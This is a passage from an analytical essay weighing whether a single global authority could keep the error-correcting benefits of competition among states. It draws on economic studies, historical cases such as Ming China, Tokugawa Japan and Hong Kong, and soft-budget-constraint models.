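The evidence is much better for businesses, thousands of which open and close. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan used records of individual stores to trace the sources of American retail productivity growth in the 1990s. They found that virtually all the growth in output per worker came from productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. Stores that stayed open throughout contributed almost nothing. Much of the gain came from national chains opening stores while single-shop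 owners went out of business.

This is mostly a success for elimination, but it is also a success for a limited kind of central planning. A chain's head office works out a good way to run a store, copies it hundreds of times, and can close any branch. But the head office has rivals, and it cannot force customers to keep the old shops in business or forbid the next chain from opening.

Economists have often found that firms in more competitive markets are more productive, and Backus (2020) asked why in *Why Is Productivity Correlated With Competition?* Competition may drive weak firms out, or it may make firms improve. These two obvious explanations match the two parts of the Price equation, but they are hard to tell apart because researchers see only the firms that have survived.

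Backus chose the ready-mix concrete industry because wet concrete begins to harden inside the truck, so a plant can only serve customers nearby. The United States therefore contains hundreds of separate markets for nearly the same product. The census recorded output in cubic yards, so a plant could not look productive just by charging high prices. About a third of the plants disappeared between one five-year census and the next.

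Backus used data from 1982, 1987 and 1992 and measured competition by the number of plants per square mile. A very productive plant might deter competitors, which would hide the benefit of competition. Backus therefore used only the differences in plant density that followed from local demand, as shown by building permits and road spending. More construction attracts more plants, but there is no obvious reason a building permit would make a plant more efficient.

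Markets with more plants were more productive, and Backus tested in three ways whether selection was the reason. If competition works by moving customers to better plants, the link between market share and productivity should be stronger where plants are crowded together, but it was not. Nearly all of the productivity difference between markets was in the simple average across plants, which ignores market share.

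The main test used a model of the decision to close. An owner learns how productive a plant is by running it, and closes it if the prospects are too poor. Backus therefore used each surviving plant's earlier productivity to estimate how much of its present productivity came from having been good enough to stay open. What was left over could be credited to changes inside the plant. By Backus's figures, doubling the number of plants raised output from the same inputs by 4.56 percent through changes within plants and by only 0.46 percent through selection, which was too little to distinguish from zero. (Backus's measure is logarithmic, so the exact gains from doubling are about 3.2 and 0.3 percent, but the ratio is still ten to one.)

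This estimate assumes that a plant's underlying productivity changes independently of the owner's choices. The last test needed fewer assumptions. If competition only removes weak plants, it should raise the bottom of the productivity range and leave the top unchanged. Productivity near the top rose about as much as productivity near the bottom. Backus notes that this does not rule out some selection, but selection alone cannot explain the pattern.

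The retail and concrete results need not conflict, because they concern different questions. Foster and colleagues asked how retail became more productive over ten years. Backus asked why, at any one time, concrete plants did better in markets with more competition. Weak concrete plants were more likely to close than strong ones, but competition did not noticeably widen this gap. The replacement of weak plants could therefore have improved every market at a similar rate, while competition improved the plants themselves.

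The studies also count newcomers differently. A study that sorts businesses into survivors, newcomers and failures treats the newcomers' whole advantage over the failures as a gain from replacement. But some newcomers are good because they expect to face tough competitors, and Backus counts that as an effect of competition on the firm itself. The industries differed too. Retailers in the 1990s were adopting new technology and a new kind of store, and it may be easier to open such a store than to convert an old shop. Elimination is probably most useful when, as in this case, the old organization cannot become the new one.

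States resemble the old shops in that their laws, habits and interest groups are hard to replace all at once. But a new country, unlike a new store, has almost no empty land to start on. When one state conquers another, it usually removes a competitor without adding a better one. The critics' best evidence for elimination therefore comes from retail, where conditions are ones that states cannot easily reproduce.

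### Three mechanisms, and what a singleton would keep

Elimination, the threat of elimination and emulation can each correct errors, and a society can have one without the others. In the New Guinea estimate, correction required groups to end. In the concrete industry, competition improved plants while they were still open. In the story of the two villages, people improved their customs without any threat from their neighbors.

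A single authority would not lose all three mechanisms to the same degree. The extent of the loss depends on whether one considers the provinces under the authority or the authority itself.

| | What it requires | Among the provinces | For the authority itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Failing units actually end. | Possible, if the authority lets a failing province dissolve. | No rival can bring it about. |
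| Threat | Leaders believe that failure will cost them something. | Possible, if they believe the authority will let them fail. | No foreign threat. Elections may still threaten the leaders. |
| Emulation | Somebody nearby does better, and others can see it and copy it. | Possible, and perhaps easier than between hostile states. | No foreign example. It can learn from its provinces, its past and its own trials. |

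The column for the provinces is fairly encouraging for designed diversity. One economic theory that Backus discusses suggests that competition can help without any danger, by providing information. An owner who sees only one plant cannot tell whether low output is due to a lazy manager or a bad year, but an owner who can also see similar plants nearby can. Voters could judge a governor in the same way. If every province had the same drought and only one had a famine, its governor could not blame the famine on the weather.

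The authority's own errors are much harder to correct, because provinces can only provide examples of what the authority lets them vary. They may discover the best way to teach reading while all living under the same unjust criminal code. If the authority imposes that code everywhere, voters have no foreign example to help them notice the mistake.

### Does copying depend on fear?

The critics' best answer is that copying among states has worked so well only because governments were afraid. Copying a rival usually hurts somebody powerful, such as a landowner, a guild or a general, who will block it unless the alternative is worse. The Overcoming Bias post on rot suggests that as outside threats weaken, large political systems are freer to suppress dissent and to spend their energy on internal quarrels and on winning favors from the state. On this view, a singleton could have thousands of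 successful towns to learn from and still have no reason to copy them, because it would face no outside threat.

Some historical cases support this. Japan's modernization followed the arrival of an American fleet, and Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon destroyed its army. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War to Britain, France and their allies. Serfdom was an error of ends as well as of means, so fear of foreign rivals seems to have helped correct a moral wrong. Fear of revolt also played a part. Tsar Alexander II told his nobles that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below.

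But some reforms have spread without any fear of conquest. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, followed by Australia in 1902 and Finland in 1906. The example mattered because campaigners elsewhere could answer an objection by pointing to a country where women voted and nothing terrible had happened. The pressure to act on it came from inside each country.

The concrete plants provide another reason for doubt. The most productive plants improved about as much as the weakest, which were in the greatest danger of closing and should have improved most if fear of closing drove the gains. The owners of the most productive plants may still have feared losing profits. This suggests that organizations can respond strongly to competition even when they are in little danger of disappearing, and a well-designed singleton might give its provinces something to lose without threatening their existence.

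Conquest became rare after 1945, yet governments went on copying one another, which makes it hard to believe that emulation depends on states being eliminated often. But this period doesn't show how much emulation would remain without foreign rivals of any kind, because governments still faced threats and competition. South Korea and Taiwan, among the most successful imitators, grew rich while facing neighbors that wanted to absorb them. Other governments were safe from conquest but could still lose investors, skilled workers and elections.

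Fear can also keep rulers from copying a rival. In August 1989 Otto Reinhold, a leading theorist of East Germany's ruling party, argued that a capitalist East Germany would have no reason to exist beside a capitalist West Germany. North Korea's rulers have a similar problem, because the more their country resembled the South, the harder it would be to justify a separate state under the Kim family. Vietnam had no capitalist counterpart after its Communists conquered the South in 1975. They began to introduce markets in 1986 and are still in power. They had other reasons for reform, but they could borrow from capitalism without raising the question of why their state should exist.

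## Does it matter that no one can forbid a winner?

A society can copy a better way of doing things only if somebody was free to try it. The critics' fourth premise is that independent states protect this freedom. Hume and Kant both contrasted Europe's many states with China's single empire, and that comparison is still the main historical test of the premise.

In *How to Organize a Rich and Successful Group* (2000), the printed version of a talk, the geographer Jared Diamond argues that an inventor whom one ruler turns away can go to another. He says that a ruler who bans something useful, such as guns, soon faces neighbors who have kept it, and either gets it back or loses a war to them. Renaissance Europe had roughly 2,000 principalities, according to Diamond, so nobody could abolish a technology across the continent, whereas an order from the emperor of China applied to all of China.

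Suppose any one ruler has a 10 percent chance of backing an unusual plan. An inventor who can ask seven rulers instead of one raises the chance of finding a backer from 10 percent to about 52 percent (1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52). The advantage shrinks if the rulers share the same prejudices or listen to the same experts, because one refusal then makes the next more likely. Having more rulers to ask also helps bad plans as much as good ones.

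### Columbus and the treasure fleets

Diamond's main example is Christopher Columbus. In Diamond's account, Columbus failed to find backing in Italy, France and Portugal, then from two Spanish dukes, then from the king and queen of Spain, who agreed only when he asked again. Other accounts give a different order. According to *Power and Patronage*, Columbus decided to try France after he had given up on Portugal and a second Spanish royal commission had just rejected his plan. Before he could go, Ferdinand and Isabella changed their minds. The surrender of Muslim Granada in January 1492 had freed them from the cost of a war, and they did not want Portugal to have the Asian trade to itself. According to a Macmillan history textbook, the monarchs also saw the voyage as an inexpensive gamble.

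Rivalry therefore helped Columbus, though mainly by putting pressure on a court that had already refused him. Historians disagree about Hernando de Talavera, the churchman who led the commission that examined the plan. *Fray Hernando de Talavera and Colon* recounts that he opposed the plan but finally accepted it. A single European emperor might also have changed his mind, but he would have had no rival like Portugal to worry about.

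The experts who rejected the plan were right about the geography. Columbus thought Japan lay about 2,400 nautical miles west of the Canary Islands, and World History Encyclopedia's *Map of the World According to Christopher Columbus, c. 1490* puts the real distance at about 10,600. If the Americas had not been in the way, his crews would have run out of food long before reaching Asia. His success is a better illustration of Hayek's argument that some facts come to light only when somebody tries something, since no commission in Spain could have known about the Americas.

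A success nobody can forbid may also be a catastrophe for other people. Diamond notes that eleven European countries soon joined the competition for colonies. The result for the people already living in the Americas was conquest, forced labor and epidemics, and there was no higher authority that could have stopped it.

Diamond's contrasting example is China. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming dynasty sent seven enormous fleets under the admiral Zheng He as far as East Africa. In Diamond's version, a new emperor decided in 1432 that the ships were a waste of money, and because he ruled all of China, his order ended the country's ocean voyages for good.

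The voyages ended after a long struggle at court. The Yongle emperor had started them, and his eunuchs kept the proceeds away from the officials who had to fund them. The officials persuaded him to stop in 1421, after lightning burned down three new palace halls. He ordered another voyage in 1424 but died that year, and his son canceled the program. Yongle's grandson sent out the last fleet in 1431 and was still emperor in 1432. An eight-year-old inherited the throne in 1435, and the officials who governed for him dismantled the ocean-going navy. Their successors blocked every attempt to revive it.

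The officials had a reasonable case for stopping the voyages. Together with a new capital and several wars, the voyages had strained the treasury so badly that the government printed money until prices soared. According to a second Macmillan textbook, the fleets followed established routes and served diplomacy more than trade, so Diamond is probably wrong to suggest that they were about to colonize Europe. Stopping the voyages may have corrected an error. The decision also didn't end Chinese seafaring. Private merchants kept trading abroad, often illegally and with the help of coastal officials, until the court legalized their voyages in 1567.

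Diamond is still right that a Chinese admiral who wanted to explore could not take his plan to a second emperor. But the same central power that ended the voyages had made them possible. The fleets existed only because one emperor ordered them, on a scale that no European king of the time could have afforded.

### A refuge for ideas

The no-veto argument is stronger for ideas than for ships. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, made it in the book *A Culture of Growth*. In passages quoted in *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017), Mokyr writes that people who owe their income and standing to established beliefs will try to keep new ones out through charges such as heresy and blasphemy, and by force if they can. Europe's division made this difficult. As Times Higher Education's *A Culture of Growth* summarizes the argument, thinkers in trouble at home could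 find refuge abroad, and courts competed to host and pay the most famous ones.

In 1633, for example, the Roman Inquisition condemned the Italian astronomer Galileo for teaching that the Earth moves, and banned his books. Five years later, while he was still under house arrest near Florence, a Dutch printer in Leiden published his *Two New Sciences*, one of the founding works of modern physics. Galileo was right, and his work could still be published because Leiden was outside the Inquisition's reach, though this didn't help Galileo himself, who died under arrest.

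In Mokyr's view, Europe needed both refuge and a shared market for ideas, where people from many countries could examine a new theory and accept or reject it. The Republic of Letters, a network of scholars who exchanged letters and read one another's books across borders, provided that market. A column on VoxEU gives the example of William Harvey, who showed that blood circulates. An English doctor recalled fifty years later that the schools of Europe had at first condemned the discovery "by a general vote". But nobody could make that vote final, and leading physicians eventually accepted Harvey's evidence.

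Diamond's talk gives an extreme example of what happens without such contact. About 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut off some 4,000 people in Tasmania from the rest of Australia. They later stopped making bone tools, though no one had forbidden it, and had no neighbors to relearn the skill from. A divided world whose parts did not communicate could lose discoveries this way, but a singleton with billions of people and good libraries probably would not.

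In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) reproduces, the economists Mark Koyama and Jared Rubin cite Mokyr's view that China had no competitive market for testing new ideas, even though its scholars shared one written language. China also had a common government, which suggests that a singleton would have to do more than connect everyone. It could protect dissenters by law, but their safety would then depend on the authority whose mistakes they were pointing out.

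Mokyr does not think that division made Europe's success inevitable. He thinks fairly small changes in history could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas. Timing is another reason to doubt that division was sufficient. Europe had been divided for well over a thousand years before the steep rise in living standards after 1800, which Mokyr calls the Great Enrichment in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (2017).

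Mokyr's more recent book, *Two Paths to Prosperity*, written with the economists Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, shifts the emphasis to how people organized themselves. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2026), Mokyr says that the difference between China and Europe was still fairly small around the year 800. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Two Paths to Prosperity*, the book argues that people in China then came to rely increasingly on their clans for education, worship and help in hard times. Europeans had weaker family ties, so they joined with unrelated people to form corporations such as guilds, universities and self-governing towns. If these bodies made the difference, a single government could in principle allow them too. The critics can answer that European towns and universities often won their freedoms by playing one ruler against another.

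### Why Europe stayed divided

The historian Walter Scheidel makes the broadest version of the argument in *Escape from Rome*. Empires formed repeatedly in many parts of the world, but nothing like the Roman Empire returned to Europe, and Scheidel regards this as the decisive break on the road to modern prosperity. According to Stanford News (2019), he means not only that states competed after Rome fell, but also that rulers, armies, churches and economic interests had to fight and bargain with one another. In a passage that Heller quotes in *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, Scheidel adds that the state system was stable enough to keep the gains from whatever worked best.

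The argument depends on what would have happened if another empire had taken over Europe, which nobody can test. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Koyama's review essay on the book, treats the use of counterfactuals as one of its main subjects. The argument may also have cause and effect reversed. If rich trading cities were better able to resist conquest, prosperity may have kept Europe divided, rather than division making Europe prosperous.

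*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) helps somewhat with this second problem by examining whether geography could explain why Europe stayed divided while China kept reuniting. Diamond had pointed to Europe's mountains and jagged coastline, but critics replied that China is more mountainous. About a third of China's traditional farming region lies above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6 percent of Europe.

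Their computer model covers the world with about 65,000 hexagons and begins in 1000 BCE with each hexagon as a separate state. In every five-year period, wars may break out along the borders, most often where the land is fertile. The side with more resources is more likely to win, but mountains, seas, heat and cold make conquest harder, and border areas sometimes break away. The researchers ran the model 30 times up to 1500. They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's land and adding the squares, so a region with one state scores 1 and a region with five equal states scores 0.2. By 1500, China's average score was close to 1 and Europe's was still about 0.2.

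They then removed parts of the geography to see which ones mattered:

| Geography in the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Real barriers, real farmland | China unifies and Europe stays divided. |
| Real barriers, equally fertile land everywhere | Almost the same. |
| No barriers, real farmland | China unifies first and Europe follows a few centuries later. |
| No barriers, equally fertile land everywhere | China and Europe unify at a similar pace. |

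Terrain alone is thus enough to explain the contrast, but it isn't necessary, because the location of good farmland also lets China unify sooner. The effect of terrain depends on where the mountains are. Europe's mountains separate Spain, Italy and France from one another, while China's leave a large, fertile plain open in the north. Whoever controlled that plain could usually conquer the rest of China.

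If geography was enough to keep Europe divided, Europe did not need to become rich before it could stay divided. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model explains where Europe's many states came from, but it contains no inventors and no economic growth, so it cannot be used to test whether division helped innovation. The coastline that made Europe hard to conquer may also have made it richer directly, by making trade by sea easier.

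### An inventive empire and some divided regions

Under the Northern Song dynasty, which governed most of China from 960 to 1127, a commoner named Bi Sheng invented movable type about 400 years before Gutenberg. The government issued the first state paper money, and an official named Su Song built a large water-driven astronomical clock. Invaders from the north carried the clock away when they captured the capital in 1127. Diamond says that an emperor's decision abolished clocks throughout China, but emperors of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries enthusiastically collected European ones.

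Diamond argues that Chinese innovation came mainly when the country was divided or under foreign rule. This fits the later Song period better than the earlier one, because after 1127 the dynasty held only the south, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count those years as a time of division. Even the Northern Song had dangerous neighbors, which may have encouraged its work on gunpowder weapons. But it could ban an invention across most of China and seldom used that power against inventors, so a government can evidently hold a veto for a long time without doing much harm with it.

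China may have fallen behind because a unified empire is fragile, which has little to do with vetoes. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) argues that a large empire is cheap to run in good times but prone to collapse in bad ones. China's single government needed only one army, while divided Europe needed many. In 1750 the average European paid taxes worth 58 grams of silver, against about 12 grams in China. But when an empire collapsed, its whole population suffered at once. During the Mongol conquest in the thirteenth century, China lost about 30 million people, roughly a third of its population. The paper counts five wars before 1750 that each killed more than five million people in China, and two in Europe.

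Before modern records, much technical knowledge existed only in people's heads, so a disaster on this scale could destroy skills as well as lives. Ko and colleagues conjecture that repeated collapses interrupted Chinese innovation. If they are right, division helped Europe mostly by keeping disasters local. That is still a reason to fear a singleton, but a single authority could reduce the danger without giving up its veto, by keeping copies of knowledge in many places and letting its regions govern themselves in an emergency.

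Division on its own has also often failed to produce growth. Diamond observes that India was even more fragmented than Europe but less inventive, and concludes that an intermediate degree of division is best. Southeast Asia raises the same difficulty, since Scheidel, as Reason reports, finds that it was as resistant to empire as Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed because Europe's geography produced several medium-sized states, whereas Southeast Asia's produced many small and fragile ones, which may have been too weak to protect or pay for new ideas. This is plausible, but the only evidence for the right amount of division is the amount Europe had, and a theory that can explain every failure as too much unity or too much division is very hard to refute.

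### Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of hereditary military rulers, comes closer than China to what the critics fear. From the early 1600s to 1868 it had one dominant government and no close military rivals. In the 1630s the shoguns forbade Japanese people to travel abroad. They limited European trade to a small Dutch post at Nagasaki and restricted gun-making. Diamond says the samurai disliked guns because they let peasants shoot their social superiors, and that Japan had no guns left when the American fleet arrived.

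Japan stopped improving its guns, but it did not give them up. Many local lords kept stocks of them, and farmers used them to drive animals away from their crops. But Japanese gunsmiths were still making much the same weapons in 1850 as in 1600, while Europeans had replaced theirs several times. For two centuries this was arguably no mistake, because Japan was at peace and had little use for better guns. It became a serious weakness as soon as foreign warships appeared in the 1850s.

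Japan's recovery offers some support to the defenders of designed diversity. The shoguns had allowed more than 250 lords to keep their own domains, taxes and soldiers, though they could move or dispossess a lord who displeased them. Two of these domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, had fought against the Tokugawa in 1600 and survived. In the 1860s they bought Western rifles and secretly sent students to Britain despite the travel ban. Chōshū defeated the shogun's army in 1866, and the two domains led the revolt that overthrew the regime in 1868. The new government modernized the country quickly, and one of its first major reforms was to abolish the domains in 1871.

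So the variation that the shogunate tolerated ended up correcting the shogunate itself, which the critics say cannot happen. But this happened only after foreign powers had frightened the country, supplied the weapons and shown what a modern state looked like. Chōshū had become a rival by 1866, because the shogun could no longer overrule it, whereas a singleton could by definition have put down the revolt.

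### How much five regions can prove

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues compare five parts of Eurasia: Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Modern economic growth began in only one of them, Europe. Britain industrialized first and other countries copied it, so the success of Germany or Japan is not a separate test. If the region had been picked at random, there would have been a 40 percent chance that it was one of the two most divided, so the fact that growth began in a divided region is weak evidence that division caused it.

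The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that division protects ideas from censors. Historians can check it by following individual books and refugees across borders, without comparing whole civilizations. Galileo's book is one of many that appeared abroad after a ban at home. The claim that a single government will usually suppress valuable inventions has less support. Song China was highly inventive, and the Ming officials who scrapped the treasure fleets had good reasons. Tokugawa Japan is the best case for the critics, and even there the harm took two centuries to appear.

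None of these governments was a singleton, though. Ming officials could not stop smuggling on their own coast, and the shoguns could not keep students from sailing to Britain. When Japan needed modern guns, foreigners were ready to sell them. A singleton with effective surveillance could enforce a ban everywhere, leaving no outsiders who still had what it had forbidden. So a mistaken ban could do much more damage than any in Chinese or Japanese history, and the damage would last until the singleton decided to lift the ban.

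## Can one authority bind itself not to rescue losers or stop winners?

A singleton could promise to let failing provinces end and successful ones spread, and to step in only when that did more good than harm. But it would keep the power to break the promise, and would sometimes have good reasons to.

### The puzzle of selective intervention

Economists met this problem when they tried to explain why companies stop growing. A large firm could buy its suppliers, tell their managers to act as if they were still independent, and interfere only when doing so brought a gain. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, points out that even a gain as small as sharing a parking lot would then make the merger worthwhile. The large firm would never do worse than the separate companies and would usually do better, so by this reasoning one firm should end up running the whole economy.

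The American economist Oliver Williamson called this plan selective intervention and argued that it cannot work. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), he breaks the plan into four promises. The new owner promises that the supplier will keep the profits it earns. The supplier's managers promise to take good care of equipment that now belongs to someone else. The owner also promises to give orders only when they bring a net gain, and to report and share that gain honestly.

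None of these promises enforces itself. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profits from one division to another. Neglected machines may not break down for years, and by then it is hard to prove who neglected them. An independent supplier could sue a dishonest customer, but when two divisions of one firm quarrel, the firm is "its own final court of ultimate appeal", as Williamson puts it. A singleton would be in the same position toward its provinces.

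The promise to reward success is especially fragile. Crémer describes a model by the economist Michael Riordan in which an owner promises a manager a large bonus for exceptional results, but would then rather falsify the figures than pay. The manager expects this and doesn't make the extra effort. An authority that judges its own provinces could likewise respond to an awkward success by redefining success.

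Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objects that Williamson's argument assumes good courts. In a country with weak courts, a firm may keep its promises to its own divisions better than strangers keep their contracts. Independent states have no strong court above them and often break treaties, so a singleton's promises to its provinces might be more reliable than promises between rival states. But a province needs such a promise before it tries something new, unlike an independent state that can defend itself.

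### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied what happens when the promise to let failures end is not believable. In socialist economies, state firms learned that the government would cover their losses, so they cared little whether they made a profit. Kornai called this well-founded expectation of rescue a soft budget constraint. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) notes that economists now apply the idea to market economies too. Governments that rescue large banks create the same expectation.

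In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995), a lender who cares only about profit makes the same mistake, so it can happen without weak or corrupt politicians. A good project needs one unit of money and pays off after one period. A poor one needs a second unit and another period, and the lender cannot tell the two apart at the start.

Suppose a poor project costs 2 units, spent one at a time, and returns 1.5 at the end. Once the lender has spent the first unit, stopping means losing 1, while spending the second reduces the total loss to 0.5, so the lender continues. People with poor projects know this in advance, so they apply for money they would not have sought if they had expected the lender to stop.

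Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the money between two lenders can solve the problem. The first lender supervises the project but has no money left for the second period, so the entrepreneur has to find another lender. Because the first lender must now share the proceeds, it supervises less carefully. The second lender cannot observe the supervision but expects it to be poor. If the expected return on another unit of money falls from 1.5 to 0.9, nobody will lend that unit, and people with poor projects stop applying.

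A singleton could copy this arrangement by dividing its rescue funds among several independent agencies, none of which could afford a rescue alone. But it would also have to promise not to merge the agencies in an emergency.

Strictness also has a drawback, because two small lenders will turn away excellent projects that take a long time to pay off. When Dewatripont and Maskin add such projects to their model, everyone can be better off with large, patient lenders, even though these waste some money on poor projects. A community whose way of life takes fifty years to prove itself might therefore do better under a patient authority than among impatient rivals.

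### When a province fails

The same reasoning applies to a province. Suppose that governing carefully requires effort worth 4 and guarantees the province a result worth 10, which leaves 6. Governing slackly requires no effort, but it produces a result worth 10 only half the time and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 5 on average. If the province expects no rescue, it governs carefully.

Now suppose a central government can restore the full 10 after a failure, at a cost to itself of 3. If it lets the province collapse, refugees and unpaid debts will cost it 5. Once a failure has happened, paying 3 is better than losing 5, so the center rescues the province. The province expects this, so it chooses a guaranteed 10 from being slack over 6 from taking care.

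| Average results | Province takes care | Province is slack |
|---|---|---|
| Center never rescues | Province 6, center 0 | Province 5, center −2.5 |
| Center always rescues | Province 6, center 0 | Province 10, center −1.5 |

The center would do best if it could convince the province that no rescue would come, because the province would then take care and the center would lose nothing. But the center can rescue the province, so it loses 1.5 on average.

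In this example a rescue costs so little that the two governments' combined result is better when the province is slack (8.5) than when it is careful (6). But the province would still be slack, and the center would still rescue it, even if rescue were wasteful. If a rescue cost 9 and a collapse cost the center 12, for example, their combined result would be only 5.5.

A center that also cared about the province's losses would find it even harder to refuse a rescue. If it counted the province's loss of 10 as well as its own loss of 5, it would pay up to 15 for one. Dewatripont and Maskin similarly conclude that a single lender that cares about social welfare finds it even harder to refuse than one that cares only about profit.

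The best reply is that the center deals with many provinces and can build a reputation for refusing rescues. Suppose it has ten slack provinces. In a typical year five of them fail, and rescuing them costs 15. Letting them collapse would cost 25, or 10 more, but if every province then took care, the center would save 15 a year from then on. A patient center should therefore refuse. But the leaders who refuse suffer the collapses, while much of the saving may go to their successors, so each group of leaders would rather rescue the provinces one last time and leave refusing to the next group.

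### When a province succeeds

The center may also have a reason to stop a success. Suppose a province wants to elect its governor in a country where the center appoints all the others. The province would lose 4 by making the change and gain 10 if it lasts. The center would gain 3 in extra taxes, but other provinces would start demanding elections, and the center's leaders would lose power worth 5 to them. They are therefore better off stopping the experiment. If the province is sure they will stop it, it won't begin, because it would lose 4 and gain nothing.

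The province will still try if it thinks the chance of a veto is below 60 percent, since a 40 percent chance of gaining 10 just covers the cost. So a veto need not suppress every experiment, but the experiments it does suppress leave no record because they are never started and never have to be forbidden. The fact that Northern Song China seldom used its power against inventors is therefore weaker evidence that its veto was harmless than it appears.

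Kindness makes a central authority more likely to rescue losers, but it also helps keep it from stopping winners. A center that valued the province's gain as much as its own would let the elections go ahead. A veto is a danger mainly when leaders care more about their own position or sincerely mistake a success for a threat to everyone.

### Hong Kong

In 1995 the political scientist Barry Weingast described a dilemma that all these examples share. A government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. Likewise, a government strong enough to protect a region's freedom can also remove it. Weingast thought limits on a government last only if its leaders find it in their interest to respect them, for example because citizens agree on what counts as a violation and would act together against it.

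Hong Kong is a good test because China made its promise in detail and in public. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China agreed that Hong Kong would keep its own economic system and way of life for fifty years after 1997. A charter called the Basic Law put the promise into effect but gave a committee of China's national legislature the final say on how to interpret it.

Hong Kong's people used their freedoms to oppose the government. After months of huge and sometimes violent protests in 2019, opposition candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. In June 2020 the same committee in Beijing imposed a national security law without going through Hong Kong's legislature. The following year China cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and set up a body to vet every candidate. The Chinese government says that it restored order and that Hong Kong's separate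 system survives.

That is largely true in economic matters. Hong Kong still has its own currency, low taxes and commercial courts. But China chose where to intervene, restricting the freedoms that threatened its rule and leaving alone the ones it found useful. It also acted when intervention put less of its economy at risk. Relative to mainland China's economy, Hong Kong's fell from nearly a fifth of the size in 1997 to less than 3 percent by 2020.

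Rival powers did not save Hong Kong's freedoms. Britain declared that China had broken the treaty but had no way to enforce it. Britain did open a new route to residence, which well over 100,000 people from Hong Kong have used.

### The special zones of Honduras

In Honduras, promises to investors have depended on who controlled the government. Its Congress first allowed special zones with their own rules in 2011, following Romer's proposal for charter cities. Romer withdrew the next year because, according to Lutter's *Local Governments Are Changing the World*, the commission meant to keep the project honest was never legally established. The Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2012. Congress then removed four judges who had opposed the law, changed the constitution and passed a new version in 2013, according to *Honduras* (2026), a Tercera Información article hostile to the zones.

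The best-known zone, Próspera, on the island of Roatán, opened almost seven years later with money from Silicon Valley investors. In 2022 a new left-wing government repealed the law. The investors took Honduras to arbitration that December under a regional trade agreement, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains. They did not challenge the repeal in Honduran courts. The case went to the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID).

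The government never finished removing the zones from the constitution, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole arrangement had been invalid from the start. The investors' main pleading, Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025), describes the court as "stacked". Yet the law the investors relied on existed because an earlier Congress had removed the judges who were blocking it.

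The arbitration is still undecided. The tribunal ruled that the investors did not have to go to local courts first, according to Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025). Honduras also argues that Próspera's zone was never lawfully established. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), issued in March, the tribunal refused to consider such objections separately and will hear them with the rest of the case. Law360 puts the claim at $10.7 billion, more than a quarter of Honduras's annual output, but the title of Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) puts it at $1.6 billion.

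Meanwhile, Próspera continues to operate. In July 2026 it agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA (La Prensa, *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación*, 2026). Two months later, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) still described the zones as "legally void".

The promise clearly did not hold, but this is weak evidence that authorities stop winners, because Próspera was too new in 2022 for anyone to know whether it would succeed. Voters who thought Honduras had given away its territory could also regard the repeal as correcting an error.

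The case also shows how rivalry can make promises more believable. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but a conservative government rejoined to reassure foreign investors. The country's renewed membership took effect on August 16, 2026 (Mason 2026, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*). Honduras must compete with other countries for investment, and the arbitrators do not answer to it. A singleton would have neither foreign competitors nor a court beyond its control.

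### Promises that governments have kept

Some central governments have refused to rescue their regions. In the early 1840s, eight American states and the territory of Florida stopped paying their debts. They had some reason to expect help, because the federal government had taken over the states' debts in 1790. This time Congress refused, even though alarmed European lenders would not lend to the federal government either for a while. Many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions, so this one refusal did a great deal to make them live within their means.

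Congress could refuse a rescue partly because states that had borrowed little had votes there and did not want to pay for the others. In the earlier example, a single center weighs rescue against collapse, but in an assembly of provinces, the careful ones have a reason to vote against rescuing the careless ones. A singleton could adopt such an assembly, though careless provinces might one day outnumber careful ones.

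Independent courts can also restrain a government, but they do not always prevent rescues. In 1992 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the federal government and the other states had to help Bremen and Saarland, which were deep in debt. In 2006 it rejected a similar request from Berlin. Judges enforce the existing rules, and a constitution that includes a principle of solidarity may require a rescue.

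Courts also need protection. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for power to appoint up to six more Supreme Court justices, after the Court had struck down much of his program. He had just won 46 of the 48 states, and his party held large majorities in both houses, yet senators from his own party helped defeat the plan. Many of them did not want any president to control the Court. The threat may still have worked, since the Court began upholding his laws while the Senate was debating the plan.

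These cases fit Weingast's view. Restraint held because people outside the central leadership had something to lose if it failed and enough power to maintain it. Such a division of power is possible inside a singleton. But these governments also had foreign lenders and rivals, so we cannot tell how long their restraint would have lasted without them.

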